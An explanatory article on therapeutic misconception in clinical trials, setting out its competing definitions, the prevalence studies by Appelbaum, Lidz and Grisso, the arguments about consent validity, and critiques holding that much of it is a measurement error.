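# Therapeutic misconception: when clinical trial participants misread the purpose of what they agree to

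## How a trial differs from treatment, and three ways to misunderstand it

Therapeutic misconception is the mistake of confusing a clinical trial with ordinary treatment, and so believing that its purpose or methods serve one's own benefit. A clinical trial tests a drug or other intervention on people to learn about it. Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz named the mistake in 1982 while studying informed consent in psychiatry. Research ethics relies on participants knowing what they agree to, so a mistake about a trial's purpose could undermine their consent. How common the mistake is, how to measure it and whether it undermines consent are still in dispute.

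Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*, a report on a lecture Appelbaum gave in 2021, describes an early interview with a 25-year-old, college-educated woman who had agreed to join a trial for borderline personality disorder. The trial compared two medications with a placebo, an inactive substance that looks like the drug. The woman knew that the researchers wanted to find out which treatment worked best. Without prompting, she described the three groups, including placebo, and mentioned that assignment would be random and double-blind. But when the interviewer asked how her own medication would be selected, she said she had no idea and added, "I hope it isn't by chance". She thought each person would probably get the medication they needed. Asked what "random" meant, she correctly described a lottery. She then wondered aloud whether the researchers were using a lottery in this trial,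 and decided that they were not.

### What a trial does that treatment does not

Grisso (2002), in *Method for a Study of Therapeutic Misconception*, describes the difference as one of obligations. A doctor treating patients owes allegiance first to their wellbeing, while a doctor running a trial must also protect the validity of the data, which sometimes conflicts with what would suit a particular patient. The trial aims to produce what research ethicists call generalisable knowledge, meaning an answer that will hold for future patients as well as for the people in the study. Most of the methods that make such an answer trustworthy also restrict what the doctor can do for each participant.

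Randomisation is the best known of these methods. If doctors chose who got a new drug, they might give it mostly to their sickest patients, and the drug would look worse than it is. Assigning participants by chance makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the drug. But participants give up their doctor's judgement about which treatment suits them.

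A placebo group shows how people fare when they believe they may be getting the drug but are not. They go without the drug under test for the whole trial. Not every trial has a placebo group, and many compare a new drug with the standard one. Blinding hides the assignment from participants, and in a double-blind trial from the investigators too, so that nobody's hopes bias the reporting of symptoms. It also means that a doctor whose patient is getting worse may have to respond without knowing what the patient is taking.

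A trial also follows a protocol, a written plan that typically fixes the dose and schedule and lists the other medicines participants may or may not take. A doctor in a clinic would raise a dose that wasn't working or add another treatment. Grisso's team drew up a checklist for reading consent forms that includes ways a protocol can depart from this approach, such as keeping doses constant, banning drugs the participant was already taking, and dismissing participants from the study if their condition worsens. Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, add the extra biopsies, blood draws and scans that researchers need to see what the intervention did. They think using such procedures in routine care might even be unethical, because the procedures limit the tailoring of treatment and can expose patients to needless harm.

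The extra tests can be a greater burden than they first appear. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2023), in *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*, mention that additional scans cause anxiety and that in some cancer trials, days spent at the hospital may offset a small gain in survival. Some participants, however, see the closer monitoring as an advantage.

Dose escalation is used in phase 1 trials, the earliest trials of a drug, which mainly aim to find a dose that is safe enough to test further. Phase 2 trials test whether the drug works, and phase 3 trials compare it with the standard treatment. In cancer research, the traditional phase 1 trial enrols some 20 to 30 people, usually with advanced disease and no standard treatment left to try. In the usual "3 + 3" design, investigators give three people the lowest dose and watch them for a set period for serious side effects.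 If nothing alarming happens, three more people get a higher dose, and this continues until toxicity appears. A participant's dose therefore depends largely on when they joined, and people who join late get doses closer to the one that does harm. Heynemann and colleagues note that this cautious approach can leave many participants on doses too low to affect their cancer if the dose finally chosen is much higher.

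### What consent asks of a participant

Before any of this can start, the participant has to agree. *Misunderstanding in Clinical Research* (Horng and Grady, 2003) uses a standard list of four requirements for informed consent: the person must be competent, meaning able to make such a decision; the investigators must disclose the relevant information; the person must understand it; and the person must decide voluntarily.

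A signed consent form is decent evidence that information was disclosed, but much weaker evidence that the participant understood it. The Multi-Regional Clinical Trials (MRCT) Center, a research ethics centre at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, held a meeting on therapeutic misconception in June 2025. According to its summary, *Therapeutic Misconception Revisited* (2025), one member pointed out that US regulations for ethics committees ensure that all needed information is disclosed but do not explicitly require that participants understand it.

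Understanding a disclosed fact involves both knowing it and recognising that it applies to oneself, which writers on consent call appreciation. The woman in the borderline personality trial could state the facts, and define "random" when the interviewer asked, but she did not apply them to herself. Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues, in *False hopes and best data* (1987), found the same thing in other participants, who understood randomisation and placebos but still expected to get whatever was best for them. Horng and Grady describe a schizophrenia trial in which some people accepted that there was a placebo group but could not conceive of being in it themselves. This was a reasonable conclusion given their assumption that the investigator would give them the best possible care.

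The distinction matters for testing. The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research, a common instrument, includes a scale for factual understanding on which an interviewer scores each answer from zero to two. Grisso's team used that scale, then reviewed the same interviews for signs of therapeutic misconception, because someone can score well on the facts and still hold the mistaken belief. The distinction also matters for remedies, since Heynemann and colleagues think that plenty of clear information may limit failures of understanding while problems of appreciation persist. Horng and Grady count appreciation as part of understanding, so when they ask whether a participant "understands" a trial, they mean both.

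### Mark, Susan and Thomas

By 2003 people were using the term "therapeutic misconception" for almost any misunderstanding a participant might have. Horng and Grady thought this made it hard to tell when a misunderstanding actually undermined consent, so they invented three patients to illustrate different kinds. All three have advanced colon cancer and want to join the same phase 1 trial of a new chemotherapy drug. The investigator estimates a 5% chance of benefit, based on analyses of similar trials. Horng and Grady stipulate that all three patients are competent, are acting voluntarily and have received accurate information from the research team, so any problem with their consent must come from how they understand the trial.

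The investigators running the trial want to find the highest dose of the drug that people can tolerate. Mark, a 63-year-old retired engineer, thinks they want to find out how well it will shrink his tumour. He sees the trial as a way of helping patients who have run out of options, and he trusts the research doctors to do what is best for him. He also puts his chance of benefit at 30% or more and expects the risks to be no worse than those of his earlier treatment, although the trial's risks are higher.

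Susan, a 45-year-old journalist, knows what the trial is for. She has considered that her dose might be too low to affect her cancer, or high enough to make her very ill. Even so, she calls the trial low-risk and estimates her chance of benefit at around 30%. Thomas, a 57-year-old painter, also knows the trial's purpose. He gives roughly the same figures as the investigator and hopes to be one of the 5% who benefit.

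Horng and Grady reserve the term therapeutic misconception for Mark's confusion of research with care. They call Susan's error therapeutic misestimation, because she understands that this is research but misjudges the odds. Mark misjudges them too. The two errors often occur together, which is partly why people treat them as one. Thomas has therapeutic optimism, which is not an error.

They find the misconception "rarely tolerable". Mark believes he is deciding about a treatment for his tumour, but the investigators are offering him a study of toxicity. The escalation design stops the investigator from adjusting the dose to help him, as his doctor could in a clinic. Because Mark is deciding about something other than the actual trial, it is hard to call his decision to join autonomous.

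There are exceptions, but they apply only after the research team has tried and failed to correct the mistake. One is a phase 3 trial that compares a new drug with the standard one, where the participant's care may hardly differ from what a clinic would provide. A high prospect of personal benefit may also excuse the mistake, since getting better is presumably what the participant wanted. Heynemann and colleagues summarise Horng and Grady as holding that the misconception is always ethically problematic. This is partly right, because Horng and Grady do think it always compromises autonomy, but they allow that other things can sometimes make up for this.

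Similar care may not make up for Mark's misunderstanding. If the problem with his consent is that he chose something he was not going to get, similar care makes the mistake less harmful to him without making the choice any more his own. Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, mention the term "dignitary injuries" for wrongs to people who lacked information essential to their decision, even if they were not physically harmed and perhaps benefited from the trial.

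Horng and Grady are less concerned about misestimation, which they call sometimes tolerable. The odds are one feature of an option, so a person can get them somewhat wrong and still know what the option is. How much the error matters depends on its size and on what the outcome means to the person. Their example is a cellist who joins a chemotherapy trial with a 90% chance of hearing loss and believes the chance is 10%. His consent may well be invalid, though a smaller mistake about something he cared less about would not have invalidated it.

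Horng and Grady say only that one might plausibly argue Susan's error was not large or personal enough to compromise her decision. This looks too lenient by their own tests. Her estimate of the chance that the drug will help is six times the investigator's, and that chance is highly relevant personally to someone with advanced cancer. They also warn in the same paper that misestimation may be especially problematic where risk is high and benefit unlikely, and give phase 1 cancer trials as the example.

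The 5% figure is out of date, though. Reynolds interviewed the oncologist Naoko Takebe for *Changing the Perception of Early-Phase Cancer Clinical Trials*, and reports that response rates of 4% to 5% used to be typical of phase 1 trials but that newer drugs have raised them. Heynemann and colleagues report that in trials under one programme of the US National Cancer Institute, 4.2% of participants responded in 1974–1982, 10.6% in 1991–2002 and 12.2% in 2000–2019, while deaths from the treatment stayed below 1%. A response here means that a tumour shrank on a scan, which may not lead to a longer or better life. Susan's estimate would still be well above the average today. But response rates vary widely between trials, so an estimate can only be judged against the trial it is about. In the phase 1 trial of crizotinib, a lung cancer drug aimed at a particular molecular target, about 61% of participants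 responded, so a guess of 30% would have been too low.

A person who gives a high number may also have understood the low one. Horng and Grady suggest that participants may doubt that a figure for a group applies to them, since any individual might differ from the group in some way that affects the outcome. Participants may also interpret probabilities differently from investigators. An investigator takes "50% chance of liver damage" to mean that half the participants will have damaged livers, while a participant may take it to mean only that damage is no more likely than no damage, and find the risk easier to accept. Horng and Grady acknowledge that this is speculation, and they do not think it would justify leaving the error uncorrected.

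Thomas, the remaining case, is an optimist who knows the facts. Hope does not interfere with an autonomous decision, and Horng and Grady think it probably helps people heal, so they would have research teams support it. But others can find it very hard to tell an informed optimist from someone who has the facts wrong, and optimism can itself feed misunderstanding. Heynemann and colleagues describe a later distinction by Jansen and colleagues between a generally hopeful character, which is harmless, and "unrealistic optimism", a bias about a particular event that can distort a decision about it. Thomas, whose 5% figure is accurate, shows no sign of this bias.

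### Which mistake counts

Researchers who want to count people with therapeutic misconception have to decide which beliefs qualify. Three definitions are in circulation, sometimes in combination.

Of the three misunderstandings, a false belief in individualised care is the closest to those seen in the early interviews. Under Grisso's coding rules, participants hold this belief if they think their own needs will determine which group they join, or that the doctor will adjust the treatment to suit them, when the protocol allows neither. Any clear evidence of the belief is enough. Participants who say that the trial is random and double-blind, but also that the treatment will fit their needs, still count as mistaken, on the assumption that people can hold conflicting beliefs. Even so, coders had trouble with some answers. Some participants said that everyone in the study would get the same treatment,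 but turned out to mean that everyone would get the best one.

The second definition is an unreasonable expectation of benefit, which Grisso's team coded in two steps. The coder first asks whether the participant expects any personal medical benefit, and then whether that expectation is reasonable for this trial. It is unreasonable if the benefit cannot happen or if the trial's methods rule it out. It is also usually unreasonable if the trial compares an unproven drug with one already on the market, unless the participant has a good reason to think the available drug would not work for them or would have bad side effects. Susan is hard to classify even under this definition, because the benefit she expects is possible and consistent with the design, but she greatly overestimates its likelihood. Whether a belief is a misconception also depends on the trial. A speaker at the 2025 MRCT Center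 meeting gave the example of a trial comparing two treatments that both already work, where a high estimate of personal benefit may be accurate. The same estimate could count as a misconception in an early trial of an untested therapy.

The meaning of "benefit" varies. In 2012, Appelbaum, Lidz and others published a ten-item scale with dimensions for benefit, individualisation and purpose. The sample benefit item in Psychiatric News is the statement that a researcher's most important task is to make sure the research helps those who take part. This item is about a researcher's priorities, so Susan could disagree with it and still hold to her 30%.

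The third definition is a failure to understand the trial's scientific purpose. Lidz and Appelbaum came close to this definition in *The therapeutic misconception* (2002), describing a participant who "inaccurately attributes therapeutic intent to research procedures". In 2001, a US advisory commission had more bluntly defined the misconception as believing that the purpose of a trial is to benefit the individual patient rather than to gather data. The commission added that expecting good clinical care during a trial is not a misconception.

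Henderson and fifteen coauthors, including Grady and Lidz, tried to settle the matter in a paper that grew out of a workshop at the University of North Carolina in September 2005. People at the workshop disagreed over a draft survey question about whether the purpose of a study was to help only the patients enrolled in it, only future patients, or both. Everyone agreed that the first answer was wrong, but they could not agree on which of the others was right. Some held that a trial is not treatment, and that any benefit to the people enrolled is a consequence of the trial, not part of its purpose. Others thought that helping them could be a legitimate additional purpose, for instance when an experimental drug is also a sensible therapeutic option for them.

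The definition they agreed on avoids this dispute. A person has therapeutic misconception if they fail to see that "the defining purpose of clinical research is to produce generalizable knowledge", whether or not the participants might also benefit. The word "defining" leaves room for a trial to have other purposes, and a participant may know about them, as long as they see which one makes it research. The definition also covers investigators and ethics committee members, since they can make the same mistake.

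Henderson and colleagues deliberately leave overestimated benefit out of their definition. They accept that the misconception may often lead people to expect too much, underrate risks or overlook alternatives. But none of these has to follow from it, and each can occur in someone who, like Susan, fully understands the trial's purpose. They also point out that trial designs vary so much that it is very hard to say in general what a realistic expectation would be. And they wanted a definition that researchers could turn into a questionnaire, so they kept to the failure that clearly interferes with a decision to enrol. This is reasonable if the goal is a clean measure, but it excludes the error that may matter most to someone who is dying and deciding whether to spend their remaining months on a trial.

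The agreement was not followed very widely. Heynemann and colleagues note that some writers still treat misestimation as a type of misconception, and they use one term for both themselves. Two other papers define the misconception differently from each other. *More than one and less than many*, on first-in-human gene therapy trials in children, defines it as a failure to appreciate how research differs from treatment. *Community perceptions, trust, and experiences of malaria clinical research and participation*, a study from rural Cambodia, defines it as the belief that a trial's main purpose is to provide individualised treatment.

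The choice of definition affects who is counted as having a therapeutic misconception. *Expression of therapeutic misconception amongst Egyptians*, a small pilot study, applied two of the definitions to the same 15 people. Eleven had false beliefs about individualised care and five had unreasonable expectations of benefit, but only four had both.

Under Grisso's rules, the woman who hoped that it wasn't by chance clearly has a false belief in individualised care, even though she described the lottery correctly. But under the definition of Henderson and colleagues, read literally, she is not mistaken, because she knew that the researchers were trying to find out which treatment worked best. Henderson and colleagues also list five things that participants should understand, including that investigators follow a strict protocol on dose and schedule. A questionnaire built on that list might pick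 up some of what she had wrong, although none of the five items mentions randomisation.

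## The case that participants commonly mistake research for treatment

Appelbaum, Lidz and their colleagues hold that the woman in the borderline personality trial made a common mistake, and that people who make it have not validly consented. *When Does Therapeutic Misconception Affect Surrogates’ or Subjects’ Decision Making* (Dunn and Palmer, 2017) quotes the first paper's description of the mistake, in which participants wrongly assume that whoever makes decisions about their care does so "solely with their benefit in mind". Almost 35 years after that first paper, Appelbaum's *How not to test the prevalence of therapeutic misconception* pointed to dozens of studies from around the world that had found the mistake, many at rates near or above 50%. The case rests mainly on the group's own interviews with psychiatric patients in the 1980s and with people in many kinds of medical trial around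 2000.

### The psychiatric interviews

The group first interviewed psychiatric patients, including some with schizophrenia and some with borderline personality disorder. Henderson and colleagues describe these patients' trials as using random assignment, placebos or untreated comparison groups, and double-blind procedures. The 1987 paper drew on interviews with 88 people, which Dunn and Palmer say took place immediately after each person consented to one of several studies. Researchers had also observed consent sessions, so they had a good idea of what people had just heard. A neutral educator had helped explain the study to some participants.

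According to Psychiatric News, about 60% of these 88 people were unaware that assignment was random, and 40% expected it to depend on their clinical needs. Half thought the doctors would adjust their dose to suit them, and 44% did not recognise that they might get an inactive placebo.

The figures mix two kinds of error. Someone who is unaware of randomisation may have missed it in a long explanation, while someone who expects the doctors to assign treatment by need holds a false belief about the trial. Appelbaum and colleagues thought participants held this belief because they were used to personal care in ordinary medicine and expected the trial to follow the same standards.

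A participant can even interpret a disclosed fact to fit this expectation. Dunn and Palmer retell the case of another 25-year-old woman, with a high school education, who had joined a randomised, placebo-controlled trial of a medication for a nonpsychotic disorder. She knew about the placebo, but she believed that the researchers would give it only to people who "might not need medication". Her belief would make sense if a doctor were choosing who got the placebo, because no doctor would knowingly give an inactive pill to a patient who needed a real one.

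The group's position depends most on the many participants who could explain randomisation but still thought that someone would choose their own treatment for them. If the only people who expected personal care were those who hadn't understood that treatment was assigned at random, clearer explanations would be the obvious remedy, and a separate concept would be of little use.

Not everyone accepts that reading of the interviews. *Therapeutic Misconception in Psychiatry Research*, a systematic review by Thong, Foo and colleagues (2016), mentions Swekoski and Barnbaum's objection to one such case, a participant who knew that assignment would be random but said that her own would depend on her needs. Swekoski and Barnbaum argue that she understood the nature of research perfectly well and that her belief came from unrealistic optimism. Optimism may well explain such a belief, but it doesn't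 make it true, and the belief is about how the researchers assign treatments, not about how well she will do. The woman who hoped that assignment wasn't by chance went further than hoping and eventually concluded that the researchers were not using a lottery. For consent, her mistake about the method seems to matter more than the reason for it.

Other researchers objected that such confusion was to be expected from psychiatric patients. They had some grounds for this, because diagnosis and severity of illness were the strongest predictors of understanding in the consent sessions, and people with schizophrenia were among the most likely to understand poorly.

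Later work suggests that this is at most part of the explanation. Researchers in San Diego described a hypothetical drug trial to 87 people aged 50 or over with schizophrenia or a related disorder, as reported in *Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument* (2006). A staff member read a one-page description aloud, stopped to answer questions and let each participant keep a copy. Participants then marked six statements about individualised care as true or false. Sixty got at least one wrong, and only a little over half knew that the researcher could not pick the most helpful medication for them. People with less education or poorer cognitive functioning tended to make more errors, but the severity of psychiatric symptoms was not associated with errors in the group as a whole.

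One wrong answer out of six is a low threshold for counting someone as having the misconception, and two-thirds of the group got at least four right. People also did worse on the items where the right answer was "false", so some may have been inclined to agree with the statements. But when the researchers asked 21 participants to explain their answers, those who had answered wrongly gave clearer evidence of the misconception. Thong and colleagues also report that the misconception was common in a study of people with hard-to-treat depression, even though the participants scored well on tests of decision-making capacity.

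### 225 people in 44 studies

The group interviewed people in other kinds of trial to find out whether the mistake extended beyond psychiatry. Lidz led the project at the University of Massachusetts Medical School, with Appelbaum and Grisso as co-investigators, and they collected data between September 1998 and June 2000.

They began by asking department heads at two academic medical centres, in Massachusetts and Pittsburgh, which of their colleagues did the most clinical research. Nearly all of the researchers they contacted agreed to help, and the team selected the studies likely to enrol the most people. Each study's recruiter notified the team when someone consented to the study and was willing to be interviewed. The team approached 263 people, of whom 20 refused, and excluded another 18 for inadequate data, leaving 225 people from 44 studies.

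Depression was the most common condition, with 51 people, followed by cancer with 38 and heart disease with 27. Others had arthritis, asthma, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or hepatitis C, and 19 were in a study that targeted no disorder. Depression and ADHD account for only 70 of the 225 people, although Thong and colleagues cite the result as a finding about those two conditions. The result is therefore better evidence about medicine in general than their review suggests.

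Most interviews took place on the day of consent, and the rest within a week. Almost everyone had yet to start the trial or had only just begun, so participants had little time to forget what the consent form contained. Interviewers told them that they wanted to learn more about why people volunteer for research and that the interview was not connected with the trial.

The interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. It began with open questions about the person's illness, past treatment and route into the study, so that people could describe the project in their own words before hearing the interviewer's. At this stage, some revealed that they did not know their "treatment" was part of a research project. The interviewer then asked a fixed set of questions, following up when an answer was vague. These covered the study's purpose, its risks and benefits, how the researchers would decide who got the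 drug, and whether they could change a person's treatment if that seemed likely to help.

### How the team decided that a belief was false

To judge whether a participant's belief about a trial was false, the team needed an account of the trial to compare it with. Grisso explains that there were three, which in the team's experience often differed: the protocol that went to the ethics committee, the consent form, and what the recruiter said aloud. The team used the consent form because nobody had recorded the conversations and it would have been unfair to expect participants to know something that appeared only in the protocol.

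This seems the best choice available, but it makes some results hard to interpret. Suppose a recruiter told someone the doctors would adjust her dose as needed, while the form described a fixed dose. If she believed the recruiter, she would count as having a misconception, even though she had listened carefully. The coding rules reduce the problem for individualised care, since coders had to check the protocol if the form left any doubt about whether the treatment was standardised. If she consented on the basis of something false, the source of the error may not matter much to the validity of her consent, but it does matter to anyone who claims that participants bring the mistake with them.

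The coders searched each whole transcript for evidence of the two beliefs in Grisso's index, individualised care and unreasonable benefit. They recorded each belief as present, absent or undetermined. They counted an ambiguous remark as evidence only if the misconception was the more likely reading, and the group generally reviewed unclear cases together.

Coders counted participants as expecting a personal benefit if they expected to learn more about their own disease. They did not count someone who said that "doctors will learn more about cancer and I have cancer," because that person would gain only as one cancer patient among many. If the consent form offered no benefit and a participant expected one, coders took this as a good indication that the expectation was unreasonable.

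The wording of one question may have raised the number of people who seemed to expect a benefit. Interviewers asked in what way participants might be better off personally by being in the project. The question assumes there is some way, so a cooperative person would try to think of one. The test of reasonableness should have removed most such answers, but it depended on the coder's judgement, and Grisso concedes that what is reasonable "is not an easy thing to assess".

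### The result and who was most at risk

*Therapeutic misconception in clinical research* (Appelbaum, Lidz and Grisso, 2004) reported how common the misconception was among participants and the risk factors for it. According to the summary in *Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument*, which Appelbaum coauthored, 31% of participants had a false belief about individualised care and 51% had an unreasonable belief about benefit. At least one of these beliefs was present in 62% of participants (93 people had only one and 46 had both).

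These numbers imply that, of the 139 people with a misconception, 24 had only the belief about individualised care, 69 had only the belief about benefit, and 46 had both. So about half of the 62% were counted only because of the benefit they expected, and the later definition by Henderson and colleagues would not count them on that ground. The 31% is the better measure of how many people confused the trial with individualised care.

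The beliefs tend to occur together. Among the 70 people who expected individualised care, 66% also had an unreasonable expectation of benefit, compared with 45% of everyone else. This fits the idea that people who think doctors are choosing their treatment to suit them will also expect to do well. But most of those with unreasonable expectations showed no sign of thinking their treatment would be tailored, so they must have had other reasons.

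People who were older, had less education or rated their own health as worse were more likely to have a misconception. The team measured health with the SF-36, a standard questionnaire. Thong and colleagues report that the association held for physical health, mental health, energy and social life. They list other risk factors from the same study, including optimism about one's condition six months ahead and a risk of death from the intervention. These associations are worrying because sicker people in more dangerous trials have the most to lose from a misunderstanding.

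Another factor on their list was the availability of an approved drug. It may partly result from the scoring, because Grisso's rule for trials that compared an unproven drug with a marketed one made participants in those trials more likely to meet the criteria, regardless of what they had understood.

The sample was not representative of trial participants. About 90% were non-Hispanic white and 70% were women, and they averaged 14.2 years of schooling, about two years beyond high school. Since less education was associated with more misconception, a less educated sample might well have produced a higher figure. All 44 studies came from two universities, where the team had sought out the most active clinical researchers, and ten of the studies supplied 60% of the participants. A few unusually good or bad consent procedures could therefore have shifted the figure noticeably in either direction.

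The team also interviewed only people who had agreed to enrol, so the sample excluded anyone who understood the sacrifice and declined to make it. This is the right group for studying whether participants have validly consented, but the study cannot show whether the false beliefs led people to enrol.

### What participants named as risks

The same team also studied the risks and disadvantages that participants saw in taking part. In *Therapeutic misconception and the appreciation of risks in clinical trials*, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2004) analysed interviews with 155 participants in 40 trials at two medical centres. They identified every statement of a risk or disadvantage, sorted the statements into categories, and then placed each participant in one of five groups.

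| What the participant reported | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| No risk or disadvantage, even when asked directly | 23.9% |
| Only incidental disadvantages, such as a long drive to the site | 2.6% |
| Only disadvantages of the standard treatment, usually side effects | 14.2% |
| Disadvantages of the experimental intervention, usually side effects | 45.8% |
| Disadvantages of the research design, such as randomisation or placebos | 13.5% |

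Only the last row bears on therapeutic misconception, and it comes to just 21 people. Nearly half of the participants knew that the new drug might harm them, a risk that any patient starting a new drug might think of. Very few mentioned that their treatment might be chosen at random, or that a protocol might stop their doctor from changing it. Lidz and colleagues conclude that people often sign consent forms with "only the most modest appreciation" of the risks and disadvantages. Thong and colleagues report that women and middle-aged people were more likely than others to recognise the risks that came from the trial's design.

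Thong and colleagues describe the remaining 86.5% as unable to cite a disadvantage of the design, which is a bit too strong. These people did not cite one, but some may still have understood the design. People asked about risks naturally think of side effects. A participant may also know that treatment is assigned by chance and not regard that as a drawback. If doctors really have no idea which of two treatments is better, random assignment does the patient little harm, and it is reasonable to leave it out of a list of disadvantages. So the 13.5% is a minimum for how many people understood that the design could work against them.

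The 23.9% who named nothing at all are harder to explain away. Unless their trials carried almost no risk, they either had not taken in the risks on the form or did not think those risks applied to them.

### Why the mistake would undermine consent

Even if all these figures are right, they show only that many participants are mistaken. People misunderstand most of the contracts they sign, and those contracts usually still bind them. Appelbaum's argument for treating this mistake differently has four steps, and critics have challenged each.

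1. Many participants believe that their own needs will shape their treatment in the trial, or that the trial exists to help them. Critics who blame measurement doubt that the answers show this. *Could the High Prevalence of Therapeutic Misconception Partly Be a Measurement Problem?* describes an experiment on whether people who hear a question about the purpose of research answer a different one, about their own reasons for taking part. Coders in the 225-person study had a long conversation to go on and did not depend on any single question, so this is less of a threat there than in a questionnaire. But a patient who talks for half an hour about joining a trial will talk mostly about herself, and coders had to infer from this what she believed about the trial.

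2. A patient is entitled to a doctor's undivided loyalty, and a trial takes some of that away. Kimmelman, whose view Thong and colleagues summarise, questions the contrast between research and care. He argues that research can have several purposes at once, and that helping the people now enrolled can be one of them. If he is right, participants give up less than the argument assumes.

3. The trial may take this away partly because the participant knowingly gives it up. *Why we should continue to worry about the therapeutic misconception* (2013) is a reply to David Wendler, who argued that worries about the misconception are themselves misconceived and distract from the larger task of obtaining proper consent. The reply is that a clear account of the main aim of research is what gives everything else in the consent process its meaning.

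4. Someone who does not realise that they are giving up personal care has not knowingly given it up, and this failure, in Appelbaum's words, "renders consent invalid". The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Steven Joffe resist this step. On their opponents' reading, they think that, with some exceptions, the mistake is worth correcting only where participants can expect to do worse than they would in ordinary care.

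The argument depends mostly on the third step, which treats consent to a trial as a waiver. The doctor owes the patient something, and only the patient can release the doctor from it. People cannot waive a claim if they do not know that they are losing it. The mistake would therefore matter even for a participant who did well in the trial, because the doctor still needed her permission and did not have it. Nor would Appelbaum be satisfied with participants who know all the side effects, since they could know these without knowing that their doctor now has a second obligation.

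The reply to Wendler is persuasive, and the early interviews support it. The woman who thought placebos were for people who might not need medication knew that the trial used placebos. Because she took the trial to be treatment, she thought giving someone a placebo was a medical decision. Participants can just as easily misread a fixed dose or an extra scan, and telling them more about such procedures would not help much while they still misunderstood the purpose.

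Appelbaum's conclusion is conditional, however. Dunn and Palmer quote him as saying that it holds insofar as the justification for departing from personal care rests "at least in part" on the participant's knowing agreement. The justification may also rest on other things, such as an ethics committee's judgement that the risks are acceptable. A critic could accept that the waiver has failed and still think the committee's review is enough to justify a low-risk trial. This is harder to argue when the risks are high or the participant is giving up an effective treatment.

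The waiver argument also applies to fewer people than the 62%. It applies to those who expected individualised care, because they did not know they had given it up. It does not obviously apply to the 69 people whose only error was to expect too much benefit, because a person can know that her treatment will be chosen at random, accept that nobody will adjust it, and still be far too hopeful about the drug.

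Appelbaum and his colleagues need a different argument for these people. According to Henderson and colleagues, Appelbaum's group concluded that participants who do not appreciate a study's purpose and methods are badly placed to evaluate its risks and benefits, and may not see "how personal care may be compromised by research procedures". This harm is to the quality of the decision and comes in degrees, which is similar to how Horng and Grady think about misestimation. The argument supports correcting the error much more clearly than it supports calling all such consent invalid.

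Both arguments extend to people who consent for someone else. A spouse or adult child usually decides when a person with dementia can no longer consent, and Dunn and Palmer point out that nobody strictly requires these relatives to show that they are free of the misconception. Dunn and other colleagues asked 82 relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease whether they would enrol the patient in a hypothetical study. Some clearly understood what research is for, and one said it "may not help her but can help others". But across this and a second study, some relatives cited a direct benefit to the patient even though the design made one unlikely. A relative with this belief would be giving up personal care on behalf of someone who may be unable to object.

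Appelbaum also has a practical argument. In a 2021 lecture reported by Psychiatric News, he said that many participants eventually find out that they were on placebo, that their doctor did not know what they were taking, or that chance had decided their treatment. Some become angry, and some have sued, claiming that researchers deceived them. He thinks that such people never join another trial and that their families and friends become suspicious too. He gave no estimate of how often this happens, but the anger suggests that these people, at least, would have wanted to know about these features of the trial before signing.

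## The case that most of the misconception is a measurement error

Appelbaum's evidence is mostly what participants said, so it depends on whether they meant what they appeared to say. The psychiatrist Scott Kim, the sociologist Raymond De Vries and their colleagues think that participants often mean something else. People may say why they joined a trial when an interviewer asks what it is for, or express hope when asked for a probability. The group made this argument in studies between 2009 and 2016, mostly with people who had Parkinson's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. If they are right, many people who seem to have the misconception understand their trials well enough, and better questions would make most of the problem disappear.

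### Answering the question that seems to be meant

The idea comes from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people use context to work out what a speaker means. In *Therapeutic misconception not well understood* (2013), a news report on one of the group's studies, Kim gives the example of someone at dinner who asks, "Can you pass the salt?" Taken literally, the question is about ability, but everyone understands it as a request.

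Questions about a study's purpose are similarly open to interpretation. Suppose a researcher asks a patient whether a study is mostly meant to help her or to gain knowledge. The researcher presumably knows the answer, and people seldom ask questions they can already answer, except in exams and quizzes. The patient may therefore assume that the researcher wants to know something only she can tell them, such as why she joined. "To help me" would then be a truthful answer, but the researcher would record it as a therapeutic misconception.

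Kim, Schrock and colleagues (2009) first tried a remedy in a pilot study of people enrolled in a phase 1 trial of gene transfer for Parkinson's disease. Their paper, *An Approach to Evaluating the Therapeutic Misconception*, describes an interview about how each person decided to take part. The researchers considered all of a person's relevant statements together instead of judging each one alone. They concluded that the best way to explore what people think research is for is to discuss it alongside their own motives. *Hope and meaning-making in phase 1 oncology trials*, a review of interview studies with cancer patients, quotes a participant who distinguished the two: "The trial's purpose is not my purpose".

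Under Grisso's rules, coders counted people who gave conflicting answers as mistaken. Kim, De Vries and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the ‘therapeutic misconception’ from the research participant’s perspective*, agree that people quite often give answers that both support and contradict the misconception. But they think this makes it hard to know what those people believe, so treating them all as mistaken could inflate the count.

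A 2013 study shows how a single remark can mislead. Its participants had joined a Parkinson's trial in which half would get an experimental gene transfer and half sham surgery, where surgeons drilled a hole in the skull but implanted nothing. Interviewers first asked about the chances of "a participant" being in either group, to test knowledge of the design, and then about the person's own chances, to test appreciation. On the first question, 83% correctly answered 50%. On the second, 55% did, and the rest commented without giving a number.

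Some comments sounded like a misconception. A person might say they would be surprised not to get "the real thing", meaning the gene transfer. But people who had given their own odds correctly made the same kinds of comment, and went on to talk about luck, positive thinking or how many people were praying for them. Kim compares them to a fan whose losing team is about to play an unbeaten one and who may say there is a good chance of an upset. This makes no sense as a forecast, but Kim says the fan "is obeying the rules of a sports conversation".

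The comparison is convincing for people who gave both the number and the comment, but less so for the 45% who gave only comments. Appelbaum would also predict a drop from 83% to 55% if some people knew that the trial used a lottery but did not apply this to themselves. Both groups talked in similar ways, so their comments cannot show who was confused or that the 45% knew their own odds.

### What patients mean by a probability

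Kevin Weinfurt of Duke University and his colleagues make a related argument about expected benefit that bears on the many people whom Appelbaum's group counted as mistaken only because they expected too much.

*Patient expectations of benefit from phase I clinical trials* (Weinfurt, Sulmasy and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes two kinds of probability statement. "On average, 5 out of every 100 patients will benefit" is a frequency statement about a group. "The chance that I will benefit is about 80%" is a belief statement, which expresses a person's confidence about their own future. An investigator may give patients a frequency statement and hear a belief statement in reply. A patient can accept the first as a fact about trials and still say the second, even though the two numbers appear to contradict each other.

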